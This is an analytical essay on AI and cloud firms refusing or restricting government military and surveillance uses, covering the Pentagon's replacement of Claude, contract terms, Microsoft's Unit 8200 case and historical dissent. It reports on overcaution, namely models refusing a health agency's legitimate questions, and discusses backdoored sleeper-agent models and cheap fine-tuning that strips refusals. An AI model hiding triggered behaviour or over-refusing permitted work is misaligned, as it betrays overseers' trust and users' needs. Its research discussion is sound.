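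A much smaller share of Google's staff protested in 2026 than in 2018. When the company made its classified deal in April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject it, and Walker publicly defended it, according to Miller (2026), in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. The 2018 letter had attracted about 5 percent of a workforce of roughly 85,000. Google's parent company now employs more than 180,000 people, so the 2026 letter represented about 0.3 percent of its workforce. The comparison is a little unfair because the first letter collected signatures for weeks. Employees also had more to fear by 2026, because two years earlier Google had fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

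Staff pressure was the main reason Google refused in 2018, so the decline of that pressure is probably the best single explanation for Google's reversal. It explains little about OpenAI or Meta, whose bans did not result from a comparable staff revolt.

### Replacing Claude

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026, the same day the Department cut off Anthropic. Replacing Claude with OpenAI's models took much longer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran.

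Claude had been the first advanced language model on the Department's classified networks, and Palantir had built it into Maven. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model itself is easy. Rebuilding what surrounds it is slow. For example, an analyst may have spent months refining instructions that make Claude sort intelligence reports in a certain way. Another model may respond to them differently, and somebody then has to find and fix the differences.

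On September 10 Emil Michael said that the Department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude and would finish by the end of the month, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's report, carried in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, says the military was still using Claude widely until about a week before the Department announced that it had stopped. People who had worked with the Pentagon told the BBC that this use included intelligence analysis and operations against Iran, and that Claude was still part of Maven.

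The announcement came about two months after the deadline Hegseth had set and, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, eight months after the supply chain risk designation. Anthropic's refusal therefore took effect about as slowly as Google's, and the military had a working model throughout because it kept using the old supplier until the new ones were ready.

The replacements seem to be good enough. Michael said that military users of Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He has an interest in saying so, but he may be right, since the leading models are close in ability and often overtake one another. Another official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home could take four hours on government systems. That official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil rather than the models on it, because the platform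 doesn't let users build AI agents or connect the models to their email.

Michael said the Department's mistake was to rely on a single model. He told CNBC that it made sure to have several partners after learning that its only one "didn't really want to work with us" on the Department's terms. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommended several suppliers, as a safeguard. But if every supplier has already accepted the government's terms, having several mainly makes each one easier to replace, so the next refusal may not have more effect than the last.

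### What the replacements agreed to

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had a third, a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Yet the contract language it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes".

The published clause on weapons bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department writes its own policy, so this is much weaker than a ban. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, and that later changes won't loosen it. But the published weapons language ties only one rule to a date, Directive 3000.09, and does so in a sentence about testing. If the Department rewrites the directive so that a certain weapon no longer needs human control,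 the two sides could disagree about which version applies.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the product. Its models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI controls, and its own security-cleared staff help run the system. A drone that has lost its connection couldn't use such a model to choose a target, but a connected drone could, and an officer could ask the model for a list of targets before launch. Preventing those uses depends largely on the safeguards and staff. Anthropic had no comparable view of how the Department used Claude.

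On March 2 OpenAI published an amendment that forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. This improves on an "all lawful uses" clause, which would probably permit such purchases. But the meaning of "deliberate" is still open to dispute, for instance when analysts looking for foreigners also collect data on Americans. On March 3, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the amendment.

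Anthropic's refusal may deserve some credit for this amendment. Amodei had publicly warned about purchased data just before OpenAI's contract came under scrutiny. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal was "definitely rushed". If the public fight did help OpenAI get better terms, Anthropic helped win Americans some protection in OpenAI's contract, even though it lost its own.

The negotiations also covered limits built into the models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was the Department's draft and that it had rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then said it was not the final version. Neither side has released the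 final text, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes that language, but both accounts imply that the Department asked for such models.

Google's terms seem looser than OpenAI's. According to TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), which relays a report from The Information, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It includes a clause that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, that clause may permit domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight. The contract also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Reuters could not verify the report.

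On May 1 the Department announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Department later added Oracle. *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (Newsmax, 2026) cites a person familiar with one company's agreement, who said it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts with some autonomy, and for respect for constitutional rights.

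These eight companies differ in how well they could replace Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mostly supply the computers on which other companies' models run. Nvidia and the startup Reflection make open models, which a customer can download and keep. An open model may be less capable, but once the Department has a copy, the developer can't withhold it and may never learn how the military uses it.

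### Why competition weakens refusal

Suppose several companies could each do a job the government wants, and each has the same chance of refusing. The government fails to get the job done only if all of them refuse. The table shows how likely that is if they decide independently. The figures are illustrative and are not estimates of any real company's behavior.

| Capable suppliers | All refuse, if each has a 50% chance of refusing | All refuse, if each has a 90% chance of refusing |
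|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 4 | 6% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 43% |

If four suppliers decide independently and each is as likely to refuse as to agree, all four refuse the government only about 6 percent of the time. Even if each would refuse nine times out of ten, the government still finds a willing supplier in about a third of cases. If the four always acted together and had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the government would fail half the time, as it would with a single supplier.

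Competition also makes each company less willing to refuse. One company's refusal stops the project only if the other three refuse too, and if each has a 50 percent chance of refusing, that happens one time in eight. An executive may therefore conclude that refusing would mean a certain loss of revenue, and perhaps punishment, for a small chance of stopping the project. Executives at the other companies can reason the same way, so all four companies may agree to work that most of them would rather nobody did.

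Companies don't make these decisions independently. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies at once to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A threat that frightens one company also frightens the others, especially after they have seen the government carry it out.

A company's refusal has more force when it has a clear technical lead, because fewer other suppliers can do the same work. If only one of the four companies could find a certain kind of software flaw, that task would put the government back in the first row of the table. This probably helps explain why the White House resumed talks with Anthropic in April, soon after the company announced Mythos. But a lead in AI may last only a few months, and if the government can wait, a rival will often catch up.

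Joint action can last longer, and some employees tried it. Tom's Hardware reported that about 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, "We Will Not Be Divided", while their company was completing its own deal. OpenAI asked the Department to offer every AI company the same terms. This could have set a shared minimum, but one well below what Anthropic wanted, because OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes".

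An agreement among the companies could run into antitrust law, which limits when competitors can jointly refuse to deal with a customer. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. A joint refusal to support mass surveillance would be about principle rather than pay, and courts give political boycotts more protection, but few general counsels would want to rely on that distinction. It would be safer for each company to publish the same limits and keep to them without any prior agreement.

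A joint refusal would also be much closer than Google's departure from Maven to the veto critics complain about, because the government would have to go without the system, build its own or force someone to help.

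## Whether the company can see and stop misuse: Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company can't object to a use it doesn't know about, even if no rival can replace it. In August 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud in a way that Microsoft's terms forbid. Three months earlier, Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found nothing wrong.

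### A clean result in May

Employees and outsiders had been asking for months whether the Israeli military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI tools to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) responded in a May statement that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service.

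Microsoft described Israel's Ministry of Defense as an ordinary commercial customer that bought software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services such as translation. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Microsoft also gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages. It examined requests for this help more closely and refused some, which it does not normally do when a paying customer uses a standard product.

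Microsoft acknowledged in the statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supported. The reviews covered neither. But the system that journalists exposed that summer ran on Azure, so these gaps don't explain why the reviewers missed it.

### What the journalists reported

The Guardian published its investigation on August 6 with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for giving the unit a customized, separate area within Azure. The unit used it to build a system that began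 operating in 2022 and stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' mobile phone calls each day.

Israel had intercepted Palestinian calls for decades because it controls much of the telephone infrastructure. Microsoft's Azure cloud let Unit 8200 store far more of them. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* reports that the unit had decided the military's own servers could not handle the calls of an entire population, about 3 million people in the West Bank and 2.3 million in Gaza. An agency that stores nearly all calls no longer has to choose its targets in advance, because an officer who becomes interested in a man today can listen to what he said last week.

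Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, reported that the military used the stored information to plan deadly airstrikes. Some of the journalists' intelligence sources also said officers searched the calls for reasons to arrest people in the West Bank. An Israeli military spokesperson denied that Microsoft had worked with the military on storing or processing data, but that denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own findings in September.

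Estimates of the archive's size vary. Lawfare cites the Guardian's figure of 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, which may include material from other units. Ara's *Microsoft stores millions of Israeli spy data used to target Palestinians* repeats the Guardian's estimate that this equals about 200 million hours of audio. That estimate assumes roughly 57 megabytes an hour, a rate more typical of music. Telephone audio often needs half that space or less, so 11,500 terabytes could hold many more hours of calls if it contained nothing else.

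The Guardian later reported that the intercepted calls alone took up as much as 8,000 terabytes. The Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military kept more than 13,600 terabytes of data in total on Microsoft's servers in July 2024. The two figures probably count different things. Sources also told the journalists that "a million calls an hour" was a mantra inside Unit 8200. That rate would mean 24 million calls a day, or between four and five for every Palestinian in the two territories, so it may have been an ambition or a peak rate rather than an average.

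### Why Microsoft missed it

In the second review, whose results Smith announced in September, Microsoft kept its promise not to read customers' stored data and used only its own business records. Such records can show that a customer rents thousands of terabytes of storage in the Netherlands, but not whether the stored data is phone calls, drone video or tax returns.

Microsoft has good reasons to promise not to search customers' files for wrongdoing. A hospital or newspaper would be foolish to use a cloud whose owner did that, and a company that can read everything can also be ordered to hand it over. But here the customer was a spy agency storing other people's conversations, so a rule meant to protect privacy also protected the archive from inspection. The Palestinians on the recordings had no contract with Microsoft under which they could complain.

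The promise only partly explains the failure. Smith wrote that the second review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft found this evidence without opening any customer content, so at least some of it was probably already in the company's records in May, when the first reviewers either didn't look for it or didn't see why it mattered.

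In May the question was whether the Israeli military was misusing Microsoft's products at all, and a reviewer could search for months without answering it. The August report narrowed the search by naming a unit, a type of data and a location. Microsoft called these "additional and precise allegations" when it reopened the matter.

Some people inside the company knew more. The journalists said they had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained internal Microsoft documents, some of which described frequent contact between its engineers and the unit. Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was storing civilians' calls, and that Nadella had not known what kind of data it planned to move. Both statements could be true if engineers in Israel were told to build secure storage and didn't ask what it was for. The Guardian also reported that senior executives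 worried that some Israel-based employees had held back information during the first review. If they had, interviewing dozens of employees was a poor way to find out what the unit was doing.

Reporters, not Microsoft, detected the surveillance, with help from people inside an intelligence agency and from leaked company files. The system had been running for about three years by then. This kind of reporting can work very well, but no company can plan on it, because it depends on a source willing to risk prosecution and a newspaper with the time to check what he says.

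### What Microsoft cut off, and where the data went

On August 15 Microsoft announced an external inquiry, which *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) called "urgent." The law firm Covington & Burling led it, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft promised to publish the factual findings when the inquiry was complete.

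Microsoft acted before then. On September 25, seven weeks after the Guardian's first report, it announced that it had disabled some of Unit 8200's storage and AI services. The Guardian described this as the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

Most of the relationship continued. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's work protecting Israel's cybersecurity. Amnesty International pointed out that the company still supplied the ministry with other products, including for military purposes. In October, Human Rights Watch published *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), which included a letter from several rights groups asking Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies. Microsoft had enforced its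 narrower ban on mass surveillance of civilians and had not judged the military's conduct of the war.

The cutoff also came late. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report. The Guardian also said the unit planned to move them to Amazon Web Services, a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the data reached Amazon. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that losing Microsoft's services would not damage the military's operational capability.

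If these accounts are right, Microsoft stopped the unit from using Azure for this purpose but not from keeping the calls. Rebuilding the system elsewhere presumably took time and money, and the new host may have been less convenient. But a cloud provider that announces an investigation before it restricts the account gives the customer time to move all its data elsewhere.

In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about this to Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Microsoft's European business. The council accused Microsoft of processing the data unlawfully and said that moving the data had put evidence out of European regulators' reach. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that the customer had chosen to move it, and that the move had not impeded Microsoft's own investigation. Freezing an account at the first serious allegation would preserve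 evidence, but a ministry could then lose the use of its computers because of a false newspaper story. If its contract allowed, a company could limit that harm by blocking bulk deletion and transfer for a few weeks while leaving the service running.

In November 2025 Microsoft gave employees a new channel for reporting suspected misuse of its technology, anonymously if they choose, and said it would strengthen human rights checks before signing sensitive contracts. The channel addresses the weakness in the first review better than hiring another outside law firm would, because the engineers who serve a customer often know more about the work than business records show. It will help only if they trust the company not to punish them for reporting.

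### The protests and the dismissals

Employees had particular reason to wonder about that. No Azure for Apartheid had been campaigning against Microsoft's Israeli military contracts since 2024. In October 2024, Microsoft fired two employees who had organized a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Two more lost their jobs in April 2025 after interrupting the company's fiftieth anniversary celebrations, and in May Microsoft fired an engineer who had shouted during a speech by Nadella.

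The protests grew more disruptive after the Guardian's report. Demonstrators set up an encampment at the headquarters in Redmond, Washington, on August 19, and police arrested 18 people there the next day. On August 26 seven people, including current employees, got into Smith's office. Microsoft fired four employees over that month's protests, saying they had seriously broken company policies and that the demonstrations had created safety concerns.

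The protests contributed to Microsoft's first review, which the company said in May was partly a response to employees' concerns, but that review cleared the ministry. Microsoft announced the second review four days before the encampment began and gave the Guardian's allegations as the reason. The August protests therefore can't explain why the company opened the second review, although they may have made it harder to drop the matter quietly or to leave the services running once the evidence came in.

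Google's employees were able to end its part in Maven in 2018 because nobody disputed what the company was doing for the Defense Department. At Microsoft the facts were in dispute, so protesters without documents could only repeat a suspicion. Employees who leaked documents probably influenced this case more than those who occupied an office.

### Project Nimbus

Microsoft had the power to turn its services off. Google and Amazon may have given up much of that power in Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that they won in 2021 to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. The 2024 sit-ins at Google were protests against this contract. When the deal was announced, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said the tender's terms did not let the companies shut down services because of a boycott or refuse to serve particular government bodies.

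In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked finance ministry documents that they said included a final version of the contract. By their account, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if they believe Israel has broken their terms of service. A company that suspended or restricted access would face financial penalties. Israeli officials reportedly wanted the clause because they feared that employees, shareholders or activists would pressure the companies to withdraw.

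The journalists also described a way for the companies to warn Israel about secret legal orders. If a foreign court made a company hand over Israeli data and forbade it to say so, the company was to send Israel a payment based on that country's telephone code. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (code 1) and 3,900 for Italy (code 39). If this is accurate, Israel could learn more about what the companies did with its data than they could learn about how it used their products.

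Google and Amazon denied that they would evade their legal obligations. Google said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. It has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Amazon said it had a rigorous process for answering lawful orders and no procedure for getting around its confidentiality duties. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law was baseless.

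These replies mostly concern the secret signals. Google's reply is more relevant to suspension, since an acceptable use policy would normally let a supplier act against a customer that violates it. But the leaked terms reportedly override the policy on this point. The Intercept had also reported in May 2025 that Google was warned internally, before it signed, that it would have little ability to see or control how Israel used its technology. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement unless somebody publishes the full contract.

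A government has a legitimate reason to want such a clause. It can't run its tax records and hospital systems on servers that a foreign executive might switch off during a crisis, and Ukrainian soldiers saw what an unexplained outage can do when they lost Starlink. But a long notice period would deal with most of that risk. A clause that forbids suspension even after a proven breach protects hospitals but also lets the government continue the breach.

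Microsoft also bid for Nimbus, and the Guardian's sources said its bid suffered because it would not accept some of Israel's demands. If Unit 8200's recordings moved to Amazon, and if the reported Nimbus terms apply to them there, Amazon has less freedom to remove them than Microsoft had. Both conditions are uncertain. But a government choosing between cloud providers can make a promise never to interrupt service one of its criteria.

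### What Anthropic could see in the Department's systems

Microsoft could see little of how Unit 8200 used Azure, but it owned the servers. Anthropic did not even own the servers running Claude once it had delivered the model to the U.S. Department of War. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this arrangement in detail in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, relying mostly on evidence that the government did not contradict.

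Anthropic trains a version of Claude and provides it to the Department or to one of its main contractors. The Department and outside cloud companies then test it by giving it prompts that resemble the work it will do and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback. If the model passes, the Department puts it into use. Anthropic can't patch the model afterward. It can only train a replacement, which goes through the tests again, and the Department decides whether and when to install it.

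Anthropic can't read the Department's prompts or shut the model down, so the two limits were only promises in a contract. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic made much the same point to the D.C. Circuit in April. This was a good argument in court because it answered the charge that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic was also admitting that it could not enforce its limits.

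Suppose an analyst used Claude to build profiles of a million Americans from location records the Department had bought. Anthropic's policy would forbid it, but nobody at Anthropic would see the analyst's requests or the risk scores Claude Gov's monitor assigned to those requests. The company would probably find out from a journalist, as Microsoft did. It could then sue for breach of contract or refuse to supply the next version, while the analyst kept using the current one.

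The company's other source of information is its business partners, whom it has to ask when it can't see how its product is used. But when an executive asked one of them about an overseas operation, Emil Michael counted the question as part of the risk in his memorandum, and it helped get the company excluded.

The Department has strong reasons to keep a supplier from reading its prompts. An analyst's prompts could reveal which foreign official the United States is watching or which building it plans to bomb, and every outsider who reads them is another person a foreign spy might recruit. It would be unreasonable to expect a military to send its prompts to a company for approval, but someone outside the chain of command could check them. The Claude Gov monitor already produces risk scores, and an inspector general with the right clearances could review the prompts with high scores without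 showing them to Anthropic.

### The worry about the next model

Anthropic does have control over Claude before delivery, and the D.C. Circuit focused on that control in September. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, quotes Judge Katsas's view that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work that the Department believed its contract allowed. According to MeriTalk, he worried that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". For example, a missile defense system that relied on a new version of Claude might classify an incoming attack as a case of autonomous killing and not fire.

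Judge Lin had considered a related fear, that a future model might contain a hidden flaw, and found it unconvincing. The Department can keep using the old model if it dislikes the new one. It had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim to have found any.

The government did have a point on the narrow technical question, though. Testing can show that a model refuses a task, but it can't guarantee that the model will never refuse. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A tester who tried only 2023 would have found nothing wrong. A dishonest developer could train a similar hidden behavior into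 a military customer's model, and the customer might not discover it until something triggered it.

That would be sabotage, however, and the experiment is no more evidence against Anthropic than against its rivals, who could do the same. An announced restriction is much easier to handle. If Anthropic tells the Department that a new model won't select targets by itself, the Department can test for that, keep the model away from weapons and still use it to summarize reports. The serious danger is that a model trained to avoid one thing will also refuse something close to it, in a case neither side thought of. The public health agency whose questions Claude refused in 2025 had a mild version of this problem.

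Trained restrictions can also fail to stop the use they were meant to prevent. An analyst could give Claude a table of phone codes, times and coordinates and ask which phones spend their nights close together. Nothing in the request would show whether the phones belong to Americans or to foreign soldiers. Claude would be useless for intelligence work if it refused every such request, but accepting them all would mean helping with the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to forbid. To distinguish the cases, it would need information about the data's source, which the analyst can leave out.

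Even so, a restriction trained into the model is the only one of Anthropic's limits that operates inside the Department's systems. A developer that drops it to avoid exclusion is left with only a contract, and can't monitor whether the Department complies.

### Three places a model can run

The table compares a supplier's position when it runs the product itself, when a government runs it on a classified system, and when the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download. It describes the usual arrangement, but a contract can change the first two rows considerably.

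| Where the product runs | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own cloud | Accounts, bills, the amount of storage and which services the customer uses. It can see content or prompts only if its terms and technical design allow it. | It can block requests or close accounts, unless the contract forbids suspension. The customer may already have copied its data. |
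| A government's classified system | Almost nothing, except what the customer or a contractor chooses to tell it. | It can refuse to supply the next version, or train limits into it beforehand. It can't change or shut down the version in use. |
| Openly released weights | Nothing, unless a user publishes something or a journalist finds out. | It can stop releasing new versions and sue over its license. It can't recall copies. |

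A developer gives up the most control over misuse when it releases a model's weights. Microsoft has admitted that it can't see how customers use software on their own servers, and the developer of an open model can't see how people use copies of it. Meta's ban on military use did not stop researchers linked to China's military from adapting Llama. Limits trained into an open model are also weak, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove them, and a government agency could do so easily. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they could remove most of that model's refusals for less than $200 with one graphics processor.

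There is room to bargain between the first two rows. OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement with the Department should let its security-cleared staff see more than Anthropic could, though how much more depends on what those staff may look at and whom they may tell. A cleared employee who noticed unlawful surveillance could not lawfully take classified evidence to a newspaper, and might not be able to describe it even to OpenAI's chief executive. The employee could report it to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but would have to rely on them to act.

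## What each form of state control would remove

An employee who sees misuse on a classified system and has no safe way to report it can still quit. As the state takes over more of a developer's decisions, quitting is usually the last form of refusal to disappear, and the company loses its own ability to refuse much earlier. The table shows how each of the five forms of state control, from weakest to strongest, affects six kinds of refusal. The entries in the compulsion row apply only to what the order covers.

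| Form of state control | Refuse to build | Refuse to sell | Withdraw service | Train the product to decline | Speak publicly | Staff can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | Yes, but it may cost the sale | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the license forbids it | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsion | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | Only if the order isn't secret | Yes |
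| State-led project | Only before signing | Only before signing | When the contract ends | Only if the state agrees | Not about secret work | Usually |
| State ownership | No | No | No | Only if the state agrees | Only as individuals, if the law allows it | Usually |

### Purchasing terms and licenses

The top row describes what the law permits, though doing it may still be expensive. For example, while the D.C. Circuit's September ruling stands, the Department can exclude a supplier for training its models to refuse certain tasks.

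Licensing leaves companies more freedom than its place in the ranking suggests. A license normally restricts what a company may sell but seldom requires it to sell to anyone. American drug makers need a regulator's approval for new medicines, yet in 2016 Pfizer tightened its distribution so that prisons couldn't buy its drugs for executions, as other manufacturers had already done. States that wanted to keep executing prisoners found other suppliers, often protected by secrecy laws, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas instead.

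A regulator can even strengthen a developer's refusal by making it a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behavior and treats them worse as a result. If a city government asks a developer for such a system, the developer can cite the law. However, the Act exempts military and national security uses, so it would not help in a dispute like Anthropic's.

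Licensing is dangerous because it gives officials leverage over developers. An official who can delay a company's main product can ask for something in return, such as dropping a limit on surveillance or toning down criticism. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce the firms they regulate into punishing someone else's speech. But a developer waiting for approval of a new model may not want to sue the official who will decide.

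### Private firms under China's intelligence law

The disputed entries for compulsion reflect uncertainty in American law about how much the Defense Production Act would let a president demand. China has a much broader duty to assist the state. Many of its leading AI developers are private companies, but Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Anyone who obstructs intelligence officers can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

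Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches. Huawei, which makes telephone network equipment, gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that the law doesn't let the government force the company to plant backdoors in its products. Article 8 also requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation project China Law Translate, thinks foreign readers make too much of Article 7, partly because the Chinese state has many other ways to pressure a company.

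Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, criticized the Zhong Lun opinion for concentrating on the text of the statutes instead of on whether anything would stop the government from demanding more. The latter seems the better test of whether a developer could refuse. Apple could ask a judge to cancel an order and could argue its case in public, whereas a Chinese company would have to challenge the security services in courts that answer to the same ruling party.

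Chinese companies sometimes resist quietly. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, and its rival Tencent had refused to share customers' loan data with a credit agency backed by the central bank. Open criticism is riskier. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, the authorities halted Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history. They cited changes in regulation, and Ant did have regulatory problems, but other executives could easily conclude from the timing that it was dangerous to criticize regulators in public.

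### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

In a state-led project, a contractor can still leave when its contract ends. DuPont gave up the Hanford plutonium plant in 1946, and General Electric took over. Before then, most objections to the atomic bomb had come from scientists inside the project.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb program, and he asked to leave.

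By Rotblat's account, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union, and he showed that parts of it were false. He left on Christmas Eve, after agreeing not to tell his colleagues why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. The work went on without him, and his example couldn't persuade anyone else because his colleagues didn't know he had objected.

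Other scientists stayed and tried to change the plan. In June 1945, after Germany's defeat, seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report, named after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They argued that if the United States launched a surprise attack on Japan with the bomb, it would lose other countries' trust and start an arms race. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

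Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. The report went to an aide instead, and it isn't clear that Stimson ever read it. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. A few days later, Compton, Robert Oppenheimer and two other senior scientists advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

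Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated July 17, had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard sent a copy to Los Alamos, but the physicist Edward Teller declined to circulate it after speaking to Oppenheimer. The original went through official channels to Groves, who held it until August 1. Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany and almost certainly never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. When Szilard tried to publish the petition later that month, the Army classified it.

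The scientists might have lost an open debate too. Officials had considered a demonstration but worried that the bomb would fail or that Japan would be unmoved. Scientists in Chicago were also divided. In a July poll of 150 of them, 46 percent chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, which officials could read as support for bombing a city.

But because the project was secret, the dissenters could appeal only to the officials running it, not to newspapers, voters or most of Congress. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making, so they had no reason to refuse.

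The scientists had much more success after the war, when they could speak publicly. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. The law that created the commission also treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it. A similar rule for AI would let researchers leave a state project but could stop them from explaining what they had seen or continuing their work elsewhere.

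### When the state is the only employer

Under full state ownership, even the freedom to quit depends on the state. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the Soviet Union's best physicists, served on the committee that ran Stalin's atomic bomb program. In fall 1945 he wrote to Stalin to complain about Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief in charge of the program, and to ask to resign. He objected more to Beria's treatment of scientists and to copying the American design than to the bomb itself.

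Stalin released Kapitsa that December but took away his research institute the following year. Kapitsa spent years in a makeshift laboratory at his country house, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 without him. He could not take his skills to a rival, because the state ran every laboratory. A researcher who left Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute today could look for work at dozens of companies abroad, so state ownership of one developer confines researchers much less than state ownership of all of them.

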